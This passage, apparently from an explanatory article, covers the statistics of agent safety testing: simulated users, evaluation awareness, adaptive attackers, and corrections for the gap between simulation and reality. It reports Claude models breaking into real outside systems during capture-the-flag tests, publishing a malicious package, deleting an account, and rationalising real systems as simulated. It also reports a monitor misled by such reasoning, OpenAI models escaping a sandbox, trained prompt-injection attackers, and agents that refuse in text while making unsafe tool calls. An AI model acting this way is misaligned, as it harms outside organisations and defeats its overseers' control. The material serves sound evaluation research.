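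Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not consistently more realistic as simulated users. They scored how closely each simulator resembled people, on a scale where different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The best simulator scored 76.0. In a small trial, they told one model how to behave more like a real customer. Some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

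Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted the shop tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer, then had people in four countries try 18 of them. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 39% of the tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, and in 31% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation.

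Part of that last result may be luck, because the simulated rates came from only five attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. Even so, the results suggest that subtracting a fixed number of points is not a reliable way to correct for simulated users.

An agent's success rate in simulation also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the success rate varied from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulated customers matched some groups of people better than others. The average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with real people was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

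Neither study counted safety violations, so they don't show whether tests with simulated users miss violations that would occur with real ones. They probably sometimes do. A simulated employee might tell the cloud agent exactly which folder to delete and confirm that a backup exists, while a real employee might write only "clean up the old files", or name a server that no longer exists, as may have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol's three virtual machines.

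Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The cloud agent's developer could ask the company's engineers to play the user in 200 of the 3,000 tasks. If none of these runs contained a violation, the runs alone would support a bound no tighter than 1.5%. But the developer could also check whether the agent asked for clarification, or came close to breaking a rule, as often with people as with simulated users.

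## What if the agent recognises the test, or an attacker adapts to it?

The probability of a violation is p = Σ P(x) · v(x), where P(x) is the frequency of scenario x and v(x) is the chance of a violation in it. A test measures this probability only if P(x) and v(x) are both the same in the test as in use. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which changes v(x) even if the scenario is a perfect copy of a real one. An attacker changes P(x) by seeking out the scenarios with the highest v(x). In both cases, the zero-failure formula still gives 0.1% after 3,000 clean runs, but that figure doesn't apply to real use.

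### How often a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. In measurements OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full records of its own runs and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the reasoning the model wrote during the runs for statements that it was being tested.

| Where the runs came from | Labelled as a test when asked | Called a test in the model's own reasoning |
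|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.2% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% |

The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Simulated deployment scored about the same as real use, probably because its conversations are real up to the model's last reply.

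The middle column probably overstates how often GPT-5.2 recognises a test while working, because the model saw the whole run and answered a direct question. The right-hand column may understate it, because a model doesn't write down everything that affects its answer. On another measure, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee its work in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the reward-hacking tests, but in 0.12% of real conversations.

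### What recognition does to the bound

Suppose the cloud agent recognises 99% of its 3,000 tests and is always careful when it does. Those runs then provide no evidence about how it treats a task it takes to be real. Only the other 30 or so do, and for 30 runs the rule of three gives a bound of 3/30, or 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). That is roughly a hundred times weaker than the 0.1% the developer hoped to claim.

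| Share of the 3,000 tests that the agent recognises | Runs left | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 5% | 2,850 | 0.11% |
| 27% | 2,190 | 0.14% |
| 90% | 300 | 0.99% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

If the agent recognised 99% of the tests, the developer would need 300,000 clean runs to get back to an upper bound of 0.1%. Making the tests harder to recognise takes much less effort. If the agent recognised only 5% of them, as GPT-5.2 did with simulated deployment, the developer would need only about 5% more clean runs than if it recognised none.

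Even the 9.5% is optimistic, because it assumes that the 30 unrecognised runs are a random sample of the agent's work. They may be mostly server restarts, which look the same in a test as in real use and rarely cause a violation. The developer would also have to know which 30 runs the agent didn't recognise as tests.

A developer who ignores test recognition can badly underestimate how often an agent will break rules in use. For example, an agent might break rules only when it thinks a task is real. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5.38% of real tasks for tests, its violation rate in use would be about 95 times its rate in testing.

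This assumes the worst case, in which a run provides no evidence if the agent recognises it as a test. If the agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, all 3,000 runs count and the 0.1% bound holds. Williams and colleagues' detection rates can't show whether it does, because they measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, not whether its behaviour then changes.

### Four tests that reached real systems

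Some of the most detailed evidence on what models do when they think they are being tested comes from accidents. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The prompts also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

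| Model | What it did | How it described the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and deleted a user's account | Real, but part of the exercise |
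| An internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system after its own target had shut down | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine after it had tried to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a campaign of 3,000 runs would probably have included none of them. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise against the same company, so the rate is a poor guide to other exercises.

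In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe their prompts. In September, it revised this view and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It now describes the models as having shown biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

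Mythos 5 shows the bias most clearly. Anthropic took the responses the model had received from real systems during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

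The internal research model was less biased but still reached the wrong conclusion. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and interpreted 31% of the evidence from that period as pointing to a real system. A fresh copy of the model interpreted 66% of the same evidence that way.

Training may have contributed. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so the models may lean towards assuming a simulation when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was fake, which was true in training. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but found that training on tasks that reward only accepting failure reduced biased reasoning.

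### Does the belief change the behaviour?

To find out what caused the harmful actions, Anthropic edited the incident records and re-ran the models from chosen points. This is a stronger method than counting how often awareness of being tested and good behaviour occur together, because only the edit differs between the versions.

The internal research model's behaviour depended heavily on whether it took the environment to be real. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model had recognised a real company and stopped. In replays without edits, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It backed off every time when Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement was that the environment was a simulation.

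Given the 5.5% figure, the original outcome may also have been lucky. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 300 actions about 82% of the time. But Anthropic points out that the decisions may be correlated, in which case a model that doesn't stop early may not stop at all.

Mythos 5 responded differently when Anthropic added clues that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on attacking in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It stopped publishing the package by its original route only when Anthropic added an explicit line stating that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in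 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, and further evidence of this did not change its behaviour. It acted against the target in about 69% of unedited replays, mostly by reading data, but this fell to 23% when a notice on the system prohibited access and to zero when the user prohibited it.

So a model can change its behaviour completely, hardly at all, or only in response to some other fact. A developer can't assume that one model's result applies to the next. This evidence is also limited, because Anthropic was studying its own models, used other language models to grade most of the outputs, and began each replay partway through an attack. Anthropic is more confident in the comparisons between versions than in any single rate.

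In these experiments, believing that the environment was simulated made models behave worse or made no difference, although the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model behaves better in a test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so the test can't show how often it would do harm in a situation that it considered real. The program running the exercise was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so none of these percentages is an estimate of p.

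The cloud agent's developer could measure the effect by running a few hundred scenarios twice, once with an obvious sign of a test, such as a server named "sandbox-01", and once with names copied from the company's real servers. Violations may be too rare to compare, but the developer could count how often the agent checks for a backup or asks for confirmation. If it does so equally often in both versions, that is some evidence that runs in which the agent recognises the test are informative. The comparison covers only the clues the developer thought to change.

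Asking the agent afterwards whether it recognised a test is less reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to one set of questions, but in 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

After release, an agent could also make the opposite mistake and take real work for a test. If the cloud agent did this as often as GPT-5.2 did when asked, it would misjudge about 160 of its 3,000 tasks each month. At the rate found in GPT-5.2's own reasoning, it would misjudge about one task every two months. An agent that is careless when it believes it is being tested would be careless with live data in those tasks.

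### Oracles that believe the agent

An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead a program that checks for violations. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reads records of agents' work, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and the responses to them, the monitor flagged about 50%.

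Removing the reasoning isn't always better. In the internal research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written that it was doing harm. A tester who uses a language model as an oracle could therefore grade each run both with and without the agent's reasoning, and have a person read any run where the two verdicts differ. For the cloud agent's three rules, a program that checks the storage, server and access logs avoids the problem because it doesn't use what the agent says about its situation.

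### Keeping a test contained

A simulated test is supposed to be safe because nothing in it is real. The incidents show that the developer has to check this carefully. For example, the cloud agent's test environment might contain a copied settings file with a working password for the company's live storage. If the prompt says that everything is simulated, the agent has a reason to use that password.

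Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models. The main requirements are:

- **Isolation.** The test runs without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- **A trial escape.** The tester first has the model try to break out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
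- **A solvable task.** The tester confirms that the task can be completed, because agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline.
- **A stated scope.** Every prompt names the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model leaves the permitted scope.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to explain away whatever contradicts it. An instruction such as "Change only the servers named in the task" can also appear word for word in both the test and deployment, so it gives an agent like the cloud agent no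 clue about which one it is in.

Where an instruction appears also affects whether the model follows it. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 record. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before its next action, but in 40% when it came three steps earlier. The incident lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule stated once at the start of a long task may have little influence by the end.

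Agents also need a way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work. In every replay where Anthropic offered the internal research model a working command and promised not to penalise it, the model gave up within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. A simulator with no way to end a task early puts the agent under pressure that it may not face in use, and may cause the violations it counts.

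Correct settings are not enough to contain the most capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test and then enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic now has a program that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs and alerts a person.

### Attackers choose the scenario

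An agent that behaves the same in tests and in use can still fail against an attacker. The developer took the operational profile from last year's maintenance requests, which may include no attacks. It would be wrong to give attacks a weight of zero or any other fixed weight, because an attacker who finds one weakness will use it again and again. The success rate in a security test therefore applies only to the attacks in that test.

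An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still succeed by making many of them. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for violations over many tasks. With p at 1%, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 95% within 300. Suppose the cloud agent withstands 3,000 independent attacks, which again gives an upper bound of 0.1% per attack. An attacker who makes another 3,000 attempts of the same kind could still have a 95% chance of success. The developer can weigh a 0.1% accident rate against the harm of an occasional mistake, but an attacker may need only one success and can automate attempts cheaply.

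Assuming that attempts are independent can make the estimated risk too high or too low. If one of 100 attack messages always works and the other 99 never do, a test of all 100 finds a success rate of 1%, and the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The actual chance is 1% for an attacker who picks one message at random and repeats it 100 times, and 100% for an attacker who tries each message once.

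Attackers can also learn from their failures, which the formula does not account for. Kachman (2026) measured the effect in *David vs. Goliath*, where an attacking language model with no tools of its own tried to get an agent with tools to use them in a forbidden way. The attacker improved by trial and error. On difficult tasks it had not seen in training, it succeeded 67.0% of the time against an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. On the tasks it solved, the average number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

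Testing this agent only against the baseline would have shown about a fortieth of the trained attacker's success rate. The trained attacker also succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, and 39.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which has extra training to resist attacks. An attacker can therefore practise on a freely available model, then use attacks that already work on the real target. The company would see only the last few attempts, so limiting each user to ten attempts an hour would not help much. These are older models, and the rates for current ones may be very different.

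An attack success rate of zero has the same weakness. PromptArmor, a security company, tests models on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, every other benchmark would have given that model a perfect record, and the zero-failure formula would have turned each record into a reassuring bound. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding attacks that others miss, but a single reproducible success would disprove a claim that a model is immune.

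A bound is still meaningful if the developer specifies which attacker it covers. For example, the developer could freeze a trained attacking model, allow it 50 messages per run, and draw the tasks at random. If 3,000 such runs contain no violation, the developer can say with 95% confidence that this attacker succeeds in at most 0.1% of runs. The bound would not cover an attacker who trains for another week or who knows the cloud agent's instructions. The transport assumption in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* limits its results in the same way.

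### Attacks that failed for the wrong reason

Security tests can also look reassuring because the attack never reached the agent's weakness. This happened in an evaluation with AgentBreaker, part of the open-source testing program garak. According to garak's documentation, AgentBreaker uses a language model to examine each of an agent's tools, write attacks aimed at that tool, and talk to the agent to check whether the attacks worked. On 2 December 2026, the software company Red Hat published results from tests on agents for customer support, travel booking and medical records.

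*Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (AI in Testing Daily, 2026) summarises Red Hat's figures, in which 84.6% of the agents' tool calls were invalid when each test was limited to 10 requests, and 55.8% with 50 requests. A missing patient or customer number caused 98.1% of these invalid calls. The agent would try to look up a record, fail, and never reach the action the attacker wanted. In a log, this can look the same as an agent resisting the attack.

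When the tools returned valid data in the 50-request tests, the agents broke a policy 79% of the time. In one medical test, an agent saved a clinical note without a clinician's approval for someone posing as a doctor. If the 79% applied to each valid call, dividing violations by all calls, including invalid ones, would give a rate of about 35%. At the 10-request limit, the same weakness would appear as a rate of about 12%.

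The same thing could happen to the cloud agent. Suppose an attacker tells it to delete the old backups, but the test environment contains no backups. The delete command fails, the storage log shows no loss, and the oracle records a clean run. If 84.6% of the 3,000 runs ended this way, only 462 would have tested the agent, and the bound would be 0.65% instead of 0.1%. Testers can prevent this error by filling the environment with valid records, confirming that the agent can complete each task when it isn't under attack, and separately counting runs that end on a missing record.

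The evaluation also compared a language-model judge, Gemma 4 31B, with the database, and the two disagreed in 668 of 1,237 cases (54%). If each verdict was a simple yes or no, random guessing would have done slightly better. It isn't clear from this figure whether the judge mostly missed violations or mostly reported ones that hadn't happened, which matters for a safety claim. Still, the result suggests that testers should use the database for verdicts wherever they can.

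Checks that rely on conversation have a related problem, because an agent can say one thing and do another. TechInformed describes a 2026 benchmark called GAP, which found that a model's refusal in text does not guarantee that its tool calls are safe. For example, an agent could write that it is not allowed to change a user's access rights and still send the command that changes them.

### Limits that don't depend on the agent

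*AI security testing*, published by the security non-profit OWASP, advises testers to report the kinds of threat they did not test, because no list of attacks is complete. OWASP also recommends testing access controls without the language model, by sending forbidden commands straight to the component that should block them. A control that exists only in the agent's written instructions doesn't count as enforced, since an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it.

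For the cloud agent's backup rule, that component is the runtime monitor. An attacker can try thousands of ways to persuade the agent to send a delete command, but the monitor checks only the command and the backup log, not the conversation. Engineers can test the monitor on every type of delete command, or prove that it works, and the result holds however the attacker words the request, unless the attacker can get the agent to write a false entry in the backup log. The agent must therefore not have permission to edit that log.

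## Can the difference between simulation and reality be added to the bound?

The cloud agent's 3,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.1% on its violation probability in the simulator, but the company needs a bound for its real servers. It could measure how far the simulator is from reality and add the difference to the bound. This is mathematically valid, and there are several ways to do it, but the difference is usually much larger than 0.1%, and measuring it takes real runs, which the simulator was supposed to replace.

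### When only the mix of scenarios is wrong

Suppose the simulator gets everything right except how often each scenario occurs. The agent's chance of a violation in scenario x is then v(x) in both places, but the scenario has probability P(x) in real use and Q(x) in the simulator. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is the share of simulated tasks that the developer would have to swap for other tasks to get the proportions right. The real violation probability exceeds the simulated one by Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] · v(x). This sum is largest when the agent always breaks a rule in the scenarios that are more common in reality and never does so elsewhere. It then equals TV, so

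p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + TV.

A distance of only 1% raises the cloud agent's bound from 0.1% to 1.1%. Three million clean runs in the same simulator would still leave the bound just above 1%. The worst case is also plausible. If 1% of the company's tasks involve a storage product that the simulator lacks, and the agent misreads that product's backup log every time, the simulator will show no violations while the real rate is 1%.

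Actual distances can be much larger. In a worked example, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses data to estimate a total variation distance of about 0.129. Adding that distance to a bound of 0.1% would raise it to 13%.

If the simulator also responds wrongly to the agent, the distance has to cover whole runs, including every state and action. Small errors then add up over a run, so a simulator that gives a wrong response once in 1,000 steps can differ from reality in up to 4.9% of 50-step runs.

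Total variation distance counts every difference between simulation and reality, including harmless ones. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, instead add only the difference in failure rates. They have the engineer assume that the real rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, and add α to the bound. They concede that choosing α "may be challenging", and the simulated runs don't help with the choice.

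Their formulas also show how much ignoring the gap can raise the chance of a false claim. Suppose the cloud agent breaks a rule in 0.055% of simulated tasks and 0.11% of real ones. It has a 19% chance of completing 3,000 simulated tasks without breaking a rule, and the developer would then wrongly claim a real rate below 0.1%. The nominal chance of such an error was 5%.

### Multiplying the bound instead

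If no scenario is more than M times as common in reality as in the simulator, then P(x) ≤ M · Q(x) for every x, and

p(real) ≤ M · p(simulated).

Statisticians also call the importance-sampling weight P(x)/Q(x) the density ratio, and M is its largest value. Multiplying by M suits rare violations better than adding the distance between the two distributions. If the developer tests the agent on company A's mix of tasks from the earlier example and then deploys it at company B, restarting servers falls from 90% of the work to 81%, and moving stored data rises from 1% to 10%. The distance between the two mixes is 9%, and M is 10. The violation probability at A is 0.029%, so adding the distance gives a limit of 9.03% at B, while multiplying by M gives 0.29%. The true probability at B is 0.209%.

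The developer could calculate M here because there were only three kinds of task and their shares were known. In practice, a single scenario can determine M. If a network fault occurs once in 100,000 real tasks but once in ten million simulated ones, M is at least 100, which raises the cloud agent's bound from 0.1% to at least 10%. The same fault adds only about 0.001 percentage points to the total variation distance. If the simulator never produces the fault, M is infinite. Like those weights, M depends on real frequencies that the company's logs may not show.

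A compromise is to exclude the scenarios that the simulator covers poorly when calculating M, and count them all as failures. If M is 2 for all but 0.05% of real tasks, the bound is 2 × 0.1% + 0.05%, or 0.25%. By the rule of three, the developer can support the 0.05% by drawing about 6,000 past requests at random and finding that the simulator covers them all. This requires only the requests, not runs by the agent, so the data is easy to collect. But a request log may not record whether the network was failing at the time, and the calculation still assumes that the agent behaves the same in simulation and in reality.

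### Running the same scenarios on real servers

The developer can drop that assumption only by running the agent outside the simulation. Suppose the company lets it carry out 300 of the 3,000 simulated tasks on real servers, under supervision, and it breaks no rules. The zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 1.0% from these 300 runs alone.

The 3,000 clean simulated runs can't lower this figure without a further assumption. An agent might break a rule in 1% of real tasks because of a hazard that the simulator lacks. It would be certain to pass all 3,000 simulated runs, so they can't help rule it out, and it would pass all 300 real ones about 5% of the time.

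Using the pairs to measure false clearances leads to the same place. Every real violation either appears in the simulator too or is a false clearance, so

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + false clearance risk.

Each term needs its own bound. If the developer splits the permitted 5% error equally between the two terms, the 3,000 simulated runs limit the first to 0.12%, and 300 pairs without a false clearance limit the second to 1.2%. The total is 1.3%, which is worse than the bound from the real runs alone. The developer also cannot use a false clearance risk measured elsewhere, because the smart-home tests found values from 0% to 100% depending on what the test checked.

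If engineers could show that the agent breaks rules at most three times as often in reality as in simulation, the bound would be 0.3%. But 300 real runs are too few to check this. An agent that breaks rules in 0.05% of simulated runs and 0.5% of real ones, ten times as often, would still have a 22% chance of completing all 300 without breaking a rule.

Paired runs are much more informative about quantities that vary in every run. If simulated backups finish instantly and real ones take ten minutes, the first pair shows the difference. Measuring such quantities can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a method that needed 18 trials with graded scores to establish a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials.

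A general claim that a simulator can be relied on to judge agents requires more trials. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) points out that a new set of simulated runs will give somewhat different scores, so a tester who wants to trust the simulator later has to allow for chance in both the simulated and the real results. At success rates like those in published robot studies, this takes hundreds to thousands of simulated and real trials for each entry in the table of results. One of the published validations the paper examines used ten real trials, and two others reported counts out of fifty.

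### Combining real and simulated results

Simulation can still make an estimate from real trials more precise. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70 of 100 real trials. In simulation it succeeds in 80 of the same 100 scenarios, and in 83% of 10,000 further ones. The first 100 scenarios seem slightly harder than average, since the robot's simulated score on them was three points lower. The tester can therefore raise the real estimate from 70% to 73%. The simulated scores are about ten points too high, but this error cancels out because the tester uses only the difference between them.

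Statisticians call the simulated score a control variate. In general,

estimate = real average + β · (average of the extra simulated runs − average of the paired simulated runs),

where β sets how much weight the simulator gets. The example used β = 1. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best β and the variance that results from n pairs and k extra simulated runs:

variance = (1/n) · [1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)] · (variance of one real result).

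Here ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results of the same scenario. As the amount of simulation grows without limit, k/(k + n) approaches 1, and n real runs combined with simulation give as much information as n/(1 − ρ²) real runs alone.

| Correlation ρ | Value of 300 real runs with 3,000 extra simulated runs | Value with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 388 | 400 |
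| 0.8 | 717 | 833 |
| 0.9 | 1,138 | 1,579 |
| 0.99 | 2,752 | 15,075 |

Luo and colleagues, at the chip company Nvidia, replayed real drives in a detailed simulator and found a correlation of 0.995 between how close the car came to other vehicles in reality and in simulation. With 781 extra simulated runs, 138 real passages through intersections were as informative as 807 real passages alone. For a four-legged robot told to move at set speeds, the correlation was 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%. They then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance still fell by only about 6% overall, partly because training the model used up 40 or 50 of the 200 pairs of real and simulated runs.

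Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method for combining many predictions with a few trusted measurements. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied it to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. Their method, SureSim, takes the average simulated score and adds a "rectifier", the average difference between real and simulated scores in the pairs. To make the pairs match better, they gave the robot's control program the same random seed in both settings and averaged simulated scores over many starting positions close to the real one.

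They tested two control programs with 60 pairs at a time:

| What they tested | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Program trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose program, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same program without the hardest position | About −0.05 | None |

In the first case, the formula for unlimited simulation predicts a saving of about 52%. SureSim saved less, partly because its confidence intervals hold for any number of trials, which makes them wider. Badithela and colleagues criticise the control-variate method on this point. In one of their experiments, its intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulated runs.

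Adding simulated runs also stops helping at some point. When the researchers raised the number of runs to 50,000 by reusing objects, the interval stopped narrowing at a width set by the differences between real and simulated scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a later robotics project that uses the same method, describes the same limit.

Creating matched pairs is often difficult, because the tester has to reproduce each real scene in the simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the paired simulation with a neural network that predicts the real score from a description of the scene. Testers can train the network on other data, such as tests of older versions or tests in another country. In one experiment, which used a detailed simulation in place of reality, data from five earlier versions of a driving program reduced the variance for the newest version by 38.4%,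 so 200 measurements gave about the same precision as 325 would have without the method. The final estimate still needs results for the new version from the conditions in which it will operate.

The formula needs the correlation between individual runs of one agent, which depends on whether the simulator predicts which attempts will fail. This can be far lower than a correlation between averages, so published correlations can make these methods look more powerful than they are. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a correlation of 0.983 between average success rates in simulation and reality for six robot policies. Using that figure in the formula would make 300 real runs as informative as about 8,900. The correlation of 0.71 in *DreamFAR* (2026) also compares averages, over six combinations of policy and task, and its simulator tended to overstate the robot's progress. *Physical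 AI* distinguishes the two kinds of correlation and recommends that researchers state which kind of agreement they measured.

### Why this does little for rare violations

For rare violations, the square of the correlation has a simple meaning. It is approximately

ρ² ≈ (share of real violations that the simulator reproduces) × (share of simulated violations that also happen in reality).

If both shares are 80%, ρ is 0.8. To measure the first share, the developer needs real violations to compare with. If violations occur in 0.1% of real runs, collecting 30 takes about 30,000 runs, and the developer can then estimate the rate from those runs with little need for the simulator.

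When neither the real nor the simulated runs contain a violation, the correlation can't be calculated. Both averages are zero, and the formula gives a standard error of zero, the same false certainty as the normal interval for a clean record. Violations that the simulator can't reproduce show up only in the rectifier, and the developer has just 300 real runs from which to estimate it. It would therefore be a mistake to assume a correlation of 0.8 and put 833 runs into the zero-failure formula, which gives 0.36%.

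In SureSim's third test, the overall correlation between simulation and reality depended on the fourth starting position, which was hard in both. When Badithela and colleagues left it out, the robot mostly succeeded, and simulation results no longer predicted the few differences that remained. An agent that is nearly ready for release is in the same situation, because it also mostly succeeds. Both papers by Luo and colleagues concern average performance and leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

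Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, take a different approach, in which a bad simulator can't make the bound wrong. To test a candidate value μ for the real failure rate, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each real trial, the tester uses a collection of simulators to decide how to bet against μ. If y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the trial multiplies the money by

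1 + λ · (y − μ),

where λ is the size and direction of the bet. If μ is the true rate, the bets make no profit on average. As with the score in the sequential test, the money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester rejects any value of μ against which it does. Simulators that have predicted well get more influence over the next bet, but only real results change the amount of money.

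In tests on artificial data and three kinds of robot, this method's intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods. With at most ten real trials, they were only 10% narrower.

For the cloud agent, even a perfect simulator would not improve the bound. The most aggressive possible bet stakes all the money on the next real run being clean, and a clean run multiplies the money by 1/(1 − μ). After 300 clean runs, the money has reached 20 times its starting amount only for failure rates μ above 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 1.0%, which is exactly the zero-failure bound. The method helps with graded scores and common failures, where the best bet is less obvious.

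### Adding the gap to the envelope

In physical systems, engineers can sometimes add the difference between simulation and reality to the safety envelope instead of to the probability. Suppose a simulator's predicted stopping distance is never wrong by more than 2 metres. A car that always keeps a distance of 32 metres in simulation will then keep the required 30 metres on the road. The difficulty is proving that the error never exceeds 2 metres.

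Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, calculate such a margin for every state x and action u. Their gap function γ(x, u) limits how far a simple mathematical model's prediction of the next state can be from a detailed simulator's average result:

|average next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γ(x, u).

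They sample states so densely that every possible state lies within a distance ε of a sample, and run the simulator 1,000 times from each sampled state with each action. They then fit a function that lies above all the measured differences. To extend the guarantee to the states between the samples, they assume that a small change in the state changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change (the multiple is called a Lipschitz constant). They also assume a limit on the variance of the simulator's results. The final margin includes an allowance for each of these sources of error.

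The method worked on a small wheeled robot, whose state is two coordinates and a direction. A controller designed with an earlier gap function, which ignored randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while the new controller hit none. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result because it covers only the average path and holds with a probability of about 96%. The second test system, a pendulum, has only two state variables.

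Sangeerth and colleagues compare two computer models. They assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measurements against real systems to future work. *SPiDR* (2025) estimates the gap between simulation and reality from how much several randomised versions of a simulator disagree. It makes similar smoothness assumptions, and its bound has a separate term for errors that none of the versions captures.

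Dense sampling is also impractical for large systems. Covering three variables with 100 values each takes a million samples, and covering ten takes 10²⁰. The cloud agent's state includes thousands of files and settings, and outcomes don't vary smoothly with that state. One wrong character in a folder name can make the agent delete the customer database instead of a temporary file.

### Conformal prediction

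Conformal prediction produces a margin without smoothness assumptions or a model of the system. The developer gives each of n past runs a score and sorts the scores. For the cloud agent, the score could be how much longer a backup took on the real servers than in the simulator. If the new run is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any position among them. The chance that it exceeds the k-th smallest of the n old scores is therefore at most

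1 − k/(n + 1).

With 300 paired runs, the chance that the next backup has a longer delay than any so far is at most 1/301, or 0.33%. If the longest delay was four minutes, the developer can count a simulated run as a violation unless the agent waits at least four extra minutes.

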